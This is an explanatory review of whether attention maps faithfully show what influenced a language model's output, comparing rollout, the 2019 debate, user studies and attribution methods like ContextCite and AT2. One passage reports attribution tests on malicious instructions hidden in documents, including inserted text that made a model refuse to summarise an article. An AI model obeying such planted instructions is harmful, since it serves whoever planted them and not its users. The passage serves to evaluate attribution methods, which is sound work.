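In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with estimates of each word's importance in a small six-layer model. The model was trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets ...". They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between these estimates and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in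 the third and 0.29 in the last.

Information can also pass through a layer without using attention. Each layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the vector already at that position, so the old contents carry over. A second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, that knowledge is in its parameters, and an attention map that shades the words of the question can't show it.

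In some recent models, most layers don't have ordinary attention weights. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model in which three out of four layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The fourth starts training with full attention and later switches to a version that uses only selected blocks of text. Kimi K3 has running summaries in 69 of its 93 layers, as Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* An ordinary attention map of either model would cover only about a quarter of its layers.

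### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a way to trace attention back through the layers to the original words, called attention rollout. It has three steps:

1. Average the weights of all the heads in each layer into one table, $W_l$.
2. Mix the table half and half with an identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that stays at its own position.
3. Multiply the tables of all $L$ layers together.

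$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

In a two-layer model, for example, "open" might give a weight of 0.8 to "Bridge" and 0.2 to itself in the second layer. An ordinary map of that layer would show nothing for "Sydney", even if "Bridge" gave 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.4 to itself in the first layer. Step 2 reduces the weight from "open" to "Bridge" to 0.4, and the weight from "Bridge" to "Sydney" to 0.3. Rollout multiplies these two weights and credits "Sydney" with 0.12.

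Attention rollout treats every head as equally important and assumes that half of the information at each position always comes through attention. It also ignores the lengths of the value vectors and the effects of the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's vectors change.

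In the verb experiment, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. It made little difference when Abnar and Zuidema tested a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The correlation between the maps and the output's sensitivity to small changes in each word was 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout is also less suited to chatbots, in which each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models in which every word can attend to every other, and they warned that it would favour early words in models without this property. Sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose that in every layer, each later token gives half its attention to the first token. After step 2, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining credit to the first token, and none of it comes back, because that token can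 attend only to itself. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together have about 0.01% of the credit.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They gave the model 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and scored how well a map ranked the words of the answer above the rest of the passage. A perfect score was 1. Rollout got 0.147, hardly better than the 0.113 for random shading. It also needed 2.7 times as much memory on average as running the model alone, even though the average leaves out the texts on which it ran out of memory. (The paper calls this a 62% increase, but its own figures give 165%.)

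Their alternative takes the highest weight that any head gives a word in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers, with a minimum value so that one low weight doesn't erase the word. It scored 0.601, and still scored 0.570 when it averaged the heads instead, so averaging is probably not rollout's main problem. The result also shows that the weights contain a good deal of information about where the answer is. But a map that highlights the answer in the passage isn't necessarily faithful, since the model may have answered from memory.

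### From translation to BertViz

Attention maps became popular because the first ones were easy to read. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a system that translated English into French and had one set of attention weights per sentence. The paper shows these weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. For "European Economic Area", bright squares link "zone" to "Area", "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European", and anyone who knew both languages could see that these links made sense.

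Even these maps had some of the same problems. Each English position already held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that attention in such systems sometimes linked different words than a standard alignment program or a person would. People nevertheless went on to read attention in transformers as a record of what the model used, and researchers still dispute whether attention explains transformers' outputs.

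Transformers had far too many grids to print. BertViz, a free tool that Vig (2019) presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, offers three views:

- The head view draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights.
- The model view shows small pictures of every head in every layer, so the user can look for unusual patterns and enlarge them.
- The neuron view shows how the individual numbers in the queries and keys produce a weight.

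Vig used the head view to look for gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When the prompt described a doctor asking a nurse a question, the model continued the text as if "she" meant the nurse and "he" the doctor. One head had the same pattern, with strong attention from "she" to "nurse" and more attention from "he" to "doctor". This makes the head worth investigating, but showing that it causes the bias would require changing the head and checking whether the text changes.

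Later tools are designed to show more at once. exBERT, described in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), combines attention maps with a search for similar examples. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many inputs together to give researchers an "attention atlas" of what the heads in a model do. These tools are used mostly by researchers and developers, who can compare hundreds of inputs and follow up a pattern with an experiment. A chatbot user with one question and one shaded sentence can't do either. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), attention weights remain a common debugging tool despite doubts about what they prove.

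### Why outsiders can't map closed models

Drawing an attention map requires the attention weights that the model computes as it runs. Anyone with suitable hardware can get them from an open model such as Llama or Gemma, because its developer has published the parameters. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run their main models on their own servers and send back text, sometimes with token probabilities, but not the attention weights, which outsiders can't reconstruct from the answer.

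A third-party tool could run the same question and answer through an open model and display that model's attention. The map might look convincing, but it would show how a different model processed the text. Only the company that runs a closed model could offer a map of that model's attention, and users could not check that the map came from the run that produced their answer.

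## Is attention an explanation of the output, and does seeing it help people?

In 2019 three pairs of researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, and they came to different conclusions. They studied small text classifiers, which do jobs such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In a typical one, an encoder turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$ that also holds some information about the words around it. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. With two possible labels, and leaving out a constant, the prediction is

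$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Bigr), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers, and $s_t$ measures how strongly the vector at word $t$ favours the positive label. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. All the information the classifier uses from the text passes through this one set of weights, so attention should explain the output here if it does so in any model.

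### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They checked whether attention agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the input for a word changes very slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much it changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention had a τ of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.44 means that, for any two words in a review, attention and gradients agree on which matters more about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

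Across all the datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. These classifiers had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text word by word in both directions and so mixes information between words. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the range was 0.50 to 0.79. They cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out aren't the truth about importance either, although the two agreed better with each other than with attention.

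The researchers then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the classifier alone. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and its attention map highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights at random 100 times changed the output by a median of 0.006. The researchers also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. The search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. It found very different weights for many other texts too. The main exception was a classifier that read hospital records. When it predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words determined it.

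The formula shows why such alternatives are easy to find. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Putting all the weight on the second word gives a weighted sum of 1, as does splitting the weight equally between the first and third. If the encoder has spread the same information to every position, the scores are nearly equal and any weights give nearly the same sum. There is some evidence that this happens. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes work by Tutek and Šnajder which found that all the words in such a classifier had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

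For many texts, the classifier would have made the same judgment if it had attended to other words, but someone who sees "waste" highlighted in a review will probably assume that the judgment would have changed.

### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer to see whether the decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible labels.

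In classifiers that attended to whole sentences, they first removed one sentence, either the most heavily weighted or a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. When only one of them did, it was usually the removal of the top sentence, which mildly supports attention as an explanation. The unchanged decisions are only weak evidence against it, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

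Next, they removed items one after another until the decision changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient, meaning how much the decision would change if an item's weight changed slightly. In every classifier whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In classifiers without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

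Even with the better rankings, the decision often didn't change until a large share of the text was removed. An attention map with three dark words would be misleading in such a case, because removing only those words wouldn't change the decision.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures but objected to the alternative weights.

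Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that a classifier learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part that computes them, then picked new ones for each text individually. The average film review in the data had 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce one prediction and was likely to succeed. Nobody had shown that a trained classifier would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention only has to be *an* explanation, and isn't false just because another one exists.

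They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Does the classifier need attention?** They fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped these datasets. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
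- **How much do the weights vary anyway?** They trained the same classifier from eight other random starting points. For short film-review sentences, the maps came out much the same each time. For patients without diabetes, they already varied a lot, which makes the alternative maps that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
- **Can another model use the weights?** They gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation.
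- **Can a whole classifier learn different weights?** They trained a second classifier, which they called an adversary, to copy the predictions of the first while attending to different words.

The adversary learned by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the gap between the predictions of the adversary ($a$) and the original ($b$), the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The adversaries were fairly successful. Their weights differed from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, with negligible loss of accuracy. But they usually couldn't match the extreme differences that Jain and Wallace had found by working on one text at a time.

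The table gives the F1 scores of the simple model with weights from different places.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

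The original weights were more useful than those the simple model learned on its own, and on three of the four datasets they were far more useful than the adversary's, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair because the adversary there was also a worse classifier than the original model (0.690 against 0.775).

However, a word can matter for the task in general even if this classifier did not rely on it for this text. The table is good evidence that attention picks out sensible words, but weaker evidence that it is faithful.

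The adversaries don't settle the question of faithfulness either. An adversary is a different classifier with different parameters, so it may reach the same predictions in a different way, and its map could accurately show that. The experiments by Jain and Wallace avoid this problem by keeping the rest of the classifier fixed, but they use weights that the classifier would never compute. The two results concern different questions, so I think both stand: the weights aren't arbitrary, and the prediction often doesn't depend on them.

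Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Alternative maps are no objection if it only has to be plausible, and researchers should then ask people whether the maps make sense. If it has to be faithful, they agree that the alternatives should concern anyone looking for the one true account of a decision.

Researchers still cite both sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter and uses attention to show which sentences of a legal case mattered, after checking how the predictions change when the top sentences are removed. That check provides better support than the weights alone. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes earlier attempts to settle the dispute as inconclusive.

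### For the answer or against it?

Attention weights are never negative, but the scores they multiply can be negative. In the formula above, a word with a large weight and a negative score pushes the prediction down, yet the map shades it as darkly as a word with the same weight that pushes the prediction up.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most heavily weighted item in an input works against the model's answer. They removed or blanked out that item and checked whether the model became more or less confident in its original answer. If its confidence rose, the item had been working against the answer.

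| | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the top item affected the output in the opposite direction from what the display implied. One of the reviews contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Attention alone couldn't show that the two phrases had opposite effects. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient mostly fixes this, because a gradient can be negative.

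The test records only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise in confidence counts as much as a large one. Some of the 28% to 40% may be items that hardly mattered. That would still be a flaw in the map, which marked them as the most important part of the input.

The same ambiguity could easily arise in a chatbot. Suppose a user writes, "My guidebook says 1923, but when did the bridge really open?" and the chatbot answers 1932. An attention map that shades "1923" doesn't show whether the model nearly copied that date or ruled it out.

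### How much of this applies to today's models?

None of the models in the 2019 experiments wrote text, and each had at most two layers of attention. A current chatbot has thousands of attention heads, and information can pass from layer to layer without going through any of them. This makes those experiments hard to repeat on a chatbot. If researchers shuffled one head's attention weights and the answer stayed the same, the other heads might have supplied the same information.

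Most of the reasons for doubting attention maps are stronger for transformers, though. Attention did worst in classifiers whose encoders mixed information between words, and every transformer layer mixes it further. Liu and colleagues found that as they added layers to their classifiers, the top-ranked item more often worked against the prediction.

Huang and Chan (2026) tested newer models directly in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They compared the attention weights from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with random scores. In one test, they kept words with a probability that depended on their scores and measured how well this preserved the model's output. In the other, they removed words in the same way and measured how much the output changed. A higher result is better in both tests.

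| | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping high-scoring words, first model | 0.493 | 0.427 |
| Keeping high-scoring words, second model | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| Removing high-scoring words, first model | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Removing high-scoring words, second model | 0.507 | 0.499 |

Keeping the words with high attention was more useful than keeping random ones, but removing them did no more damage on average than removing random ones. We would expect this if the same information also appeared elsewhere in the text. The first model's removal result depends heavily on one set of yes-or-no questions, where attention did much worse than random. On the other four datasets combined, it did somewhat better. The last layer may also be a poor choice, since the method that worked best for Lan and colleagues combines all the layers.

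*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. In the prompts where the model had the strongest tendency to use that word, it gave "Do not" an average attention weight of 0.006 whether or not it obeyed. The forbidden word's average weight was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. Someone comparing the two attention maps could not tell which was which. These figures are averages over heads, however, so differences in a few heads might not show up.

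In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) also tried to change models' behaviour by redirecting their attention. They increased four small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help the models keep track of earlier text. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but two of the models showed no reliable benefit. A third improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, and the fourth got worse, though in only two runs.

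Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does rather than driving it. Their experiment is too weak to support such a broad claim. They moved attention to words such as "of" instead of words that carry the facts. The average weight on the targeted tokens rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and they confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions away.

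Their other argument is that a model whose attention fades faster with distance isn't worse at recalling facts, but it was worse in the comparison they rely on most. Attention faded faster in the smaller Llama model than in Meta's OPT model, and at a distance of 80 tokens Llama picked the right name in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84.0% for OPT.

Although the figures from 2019 don't apply to chatbots, the warning still does. Attention in current models contains some information about which words matter, but a map alone doesn't show that the shaded words produced the answer.

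### Do the maps help people?

Neither of the two user studies described here found that a map helped people notice mistakes, though even an imperfect map could. Both studies used images.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people when the maps are reasonably faithful. They chose a program that identifies birds in photographs because earlier work suggested that heatmaps match what matters to image classifiers. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool and split them into nine groups. Five groups saw different kinds of heatmap, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the program's predictions. Participants then judged which images the program would get right.

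The study measured how well people predicted the program's successes and failures, although it calls the results "trust" and "reliance". None of the heatmaps made a significant difference compared with no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heatmaps. One told people which concepts mattered, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other showed what would have to change in the image for the program to decide differently. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

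The title overstates what the study can show. The bird classifier has no attention layers, and the paper uses "attention" to mean any heatmap that marks important regions. The paper doesn't report the scores for trust and reliance. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) used real attention weights from a small transformer that answers questions about pictures. The attention map highlighted the picture using the average weights from the transformer's last layer. Participants saw a picture and a question, with or without the map, and earned a bonus for accurately predicting whether the system would answer correctly.

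People were right 57.18% of the time without an attention map and 56.87% with one. The difference is far too small to show that the maps did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. Both figures are close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

The researchers also looked into why the maps didn't help. They scored how closely each map matched records of where people look when answering the same questions. Participants more often expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the region that a person would look at. But the system's maps matched human attention about equally well whether its answer was right (a correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31). For example, when the question was "What kind of truck is this?" and the picture showed a dump truck, the system answered "pickup" even though its map highlighted the truck.

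This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. A clear picture of one large object might both produce a sensible map and make the question look easy. If so, people would have expected a right answer even without the map.

Ray and colleagues tried to solve the problem by adding a second map, which highlights regions where the system is likely to go wrong. To draw it, they trained a separate program to predict when the system would fail, so the map is closer to a visual confidence tag than to an explanation of how the system reached its answer. They report that people who saw helpful versions of both maps predicted the system's performance about 30% better.

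Sevastjanova and El-Assady warned of a similar mistake with text, and chatbot users seem likely to make it too. An attention map of the bridge question will probably look equally sensible whether the model answers 1932 or 1923, so a reader who takes the shading as a sign that the answer is right will be reassured in both cases.

That guess is based on pictures and may not hold for text. Bibal and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Galassi and colleagues caution that people understand images and text very differently, so researchers should test whether findings about one hold for the other. Participants in the picture study also had to make their prediction without seeing the system's answer, whereas a chatbot user can read the answer and may know enough to doubt it.

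Bibal and colleagues list five papers that evaluate attention with human participants or human judgements, mostly on tasks such as classifying text or answering questions about a passage. The models were recurrent networks, BERT and others of that generation, not chatbots. Huang and Chan tested their maps only for faithfulness, and they note that without large user studies it is hard to say which kind of map people would find easier to interpret.

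None of the experiments described here gave ordinary chatbot users an attention map and measured whether they accepted fewer wrong answers. Experiments like this have been done for confidence tags and source links, with hundreds of people. Designers have very little evidence about what chatbot users will do with an attention map, and the closest evidence, from pictures, isn't encouraging.

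## Which other methods show more reliably what influenced an output?

Researchers can test whether a web page influenced an answer by deleting the page from the model's input and seeing what changes. Input attribution methods score how much each part of the input influenced the output. Most of those described below either remove text or predict the effect of removing it.

The program doesn't ask for a new answer, which might differ only in its wording. It keeps the original answer $R$ and has the model compute the probability of writing exactly that text, with the full input $C$ and then without source $s_i$:

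$$\text{score}_i = \ln p(R \mid C) - \ln p(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i)$$

Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 with an encyclopedia page in its input and 0.1 without it. The page scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. A page whose removal doesn't change the probability scores 0. This score measures a page's effect on the statement, whereas the planting test shows what changes a citation.

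### Two pages with the same fact

Now suppose the search finds two pages, A and B, that both give the date, and the model needs only one of them.

| Pages in the input | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

When two pages contain the same information, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero, although the model probably couldn't answer if both were removed. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with training data, where two copyright owners with nearly identical material might both receive no royalties. The problem is likely to be common in chatbots too, because pages that a search finds for one question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out.

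The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the probability when it is added. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each page gets a value of 0.4.

The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly, from four for two pages to more than a million for twenty. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the method to divide revenue among the documents behind a summary, but has to approximate the Shapley values.

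### ContextCite: a simple model of many removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with far fewer combinations. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the input documents into sentences and delete a random half of them, on average. Do this 32 times.
2. Each time, compute the probability $p$ of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value.
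3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, and a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 removals can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences.

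Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, though they can happen in parallel and also cover every other statement in the answer. They tested the scores on news summaries and two kinds of factual question, by removing the top-scoring sentences and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Averaged attention did nearly as well for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

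The method also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about twenty cases each. In one apparent failure, the researchers inserted text into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a model refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the inserted text.

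Duplicate sources are still a problem. In the two-page example, a linear fit to the plain probabilities gives each page 0.4, the same as the Shapley value. But the fit also predicts that removing one page would lower the probability by 0.4, when the probability would not change. With five such pages, one page matters only if the other four are absent, which happens in one of sixteen random removals. Each page's score falls to 0.05, compared with a Shapley value of 0.16. A single long document can have the same problem, since *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that the same fact often appears in several places in long documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit to check whether the linear model predicts their effects.

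If the model learned the bridge's date in training, removing the encyclopedia page may change little even if the model did read the date there, because it can still recall it from training. A low score therefore can't prove that the page played no part. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether scores from recent attribution methods, including ContextCite, could distinguish knowledge from the input from knowledge the model already had. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the scores did no better than chance. ContextCite was still the best at predicting the effects of removals.

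### Attention weights checked against removals

The 2019 dispute was about whether attention weights are evidence of influence on their own. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead ask which weights predict the effects of removal. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient $\theta$ and adds up the weighted attention that the heads pay to source $i$:

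$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

The researchers learn AT2's coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so AT2 takes less computation in total after about 2,000 answers.

The coefficients matter because different heads attend to very different words. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, one head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in its answer. Two others attended to words that seemed unrelated. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

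AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each answer. It worked about as well with coefficients from general examples as with ones from the task at hand. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar approach for models that reason about images.

Attention can therefore provide evidence of influence, but that evidence comes from comparing it with the effects of removing sources. The comparison may favour attention, because AT2 "removes" a source by stopping every head from attending to it rather than by deleting the text. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's attention weights.

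### Gradients

Like leave-one-out, gradients can miss the influence of duplicate pages, because a tiny change to one page makes no difference while the other is there.

Integrated gradients, a popular variant, starts from a blank input and adds up the gradients along a path to the real one. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (page absent) to 1 (page present), and suppose the output is $f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. With both pages present, the gradient for A is $1 - b = 0$. Along the path from blank to full, where $a$ and $b$ both equal $t$, the total for A is

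$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so each page again gets half the credit.

In theory, these scores add up to the full change in the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that they didn't in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. With 200 steps along the path, the typical gap was 47% of the change. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed. The ranking was still useful, since removing the top-scoring tokens did more damage than removing random ones for 91% of the words tested. Such scores may therefore show which words matter more, but not each word's exact share.

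### Influence through the model's own words

ContextCite can miss a source that matters, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a page gives a man's year of birth, and a chatbot writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the page makes the first sentence less likely, but it may not affect the second, because the model can still use the "1990" in its own answer. The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

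Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the sentences a model generates between the prompt and its answer. Their method, CAGE, uses scores from any existing attribution method to record how strongly each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest so that each sentence's scores add up to 1, and multiplies them along every path back to the prompt.

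If 0.8 of the influence on the sentence about his age comes from the sentence about his birth, and 0.9 of the influence on the birth sentence comes from the page, then the page accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the influence on the age sentence. A method that ignores the chatbot's own sentences would assign the page no influence on it.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair share of the credit. CAGE raised this share in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average and by up to 134%. Most of the average gain came from two of the five scoring methods, and the average for the other three was about 9%. Even in the best combination, only 64% of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share. The test assumes that the model used every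 sentence a correct solution needs, which may be false when the model gets the problem wrong.

The removal tests don't depend on that assumption. CAGE improved the results in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% for two of the datasets and 16% for the third. Some gains were tiny, though, and Walker and Ewetz didn't compare it with ContextCite or AT2.

They describe the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a direct reading of the model's computation. They also set negative scores to zero, so the graph, like an attention map, can't show which parts of the prompt made the answer less likely.

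### Tests where researchers know the right explanation

Removal is a natural way to test attribution, but it favors methods built to predict removals. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues set up cases in which they knew what the model had used (*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, 2025). They put false facts in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, so a model that answers "Ankara" must have used that passage. Other cases had two passages with different false answers, or an irrelevant passage.

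They tested four ways of highlighting words on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- Single-word removal blanks out one token at a time.
- Integrated gradients works as described above.
- Attention shows the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows what that head attends to.

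The table's first two columns show how much the five strongest highlights reduce uncertainty about what the model used. A score of 100% would mean the highlights settle the question every time. The last column shows how highly each method ranks the answer word in a single false passage. A score of 1 means the answer word always ranks first, and 0.33 roughly corresponds to third place.

| | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? | Rank score of the answer word |
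|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Single-word removal | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower than both above | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | lower than both above | 0.147 |

MechLight did best overall, but it needs the rival answer as an input, which the experiment provides and an ordinary chatbot question doesn't. Single-word removal sometimes did as well, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Even the best methods removed at most a quarter of the uncertainty about which source the model had used.

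All four methods got worse as the passages got longer. In long texts, removal and gradients tended to favour the later of two passages, while the methods based on attention tended to favour the earlier one. Two methods could therefore point to different sources for the same answer. When the highlights missed the answer word, they often marked words like "The", a name next to the answer, or part of the question.

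These tests cover only short answers that contradict what the model already knows. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has an equivalent test for cases where the source and the model's memory agree, which is probably the usual situation when a chatbot answers a factual question.

### When random highlights win

A badly designed test can favor the wrong method. Huang and Chan found this flaw in the original version of the word-keeping test they used to compare attention with random scores. That version used each word's score directly as its chance of staying in the text, so a method that gave every word a high score kept more words and had an advantage.

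On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on this test. Integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, and attention kept 17 and got 0.052. The random scores beat all six established methods in the comparison.

Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average chance of keeping a word matches a target $\pi$:

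$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Random scores then came last on this test for both models. But no method was clearly best. On the opposite test, which removes high-scoring words, Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention had the best average for both models. One of those leads was small (0.520 against 0.517), and the other depended entirely on the yes-or-no questions that had also skewed the result for attention. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. That limit may be partly unavoidable, because a model needs the surrounding text to make sense of the important words.

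### The score depends on the question

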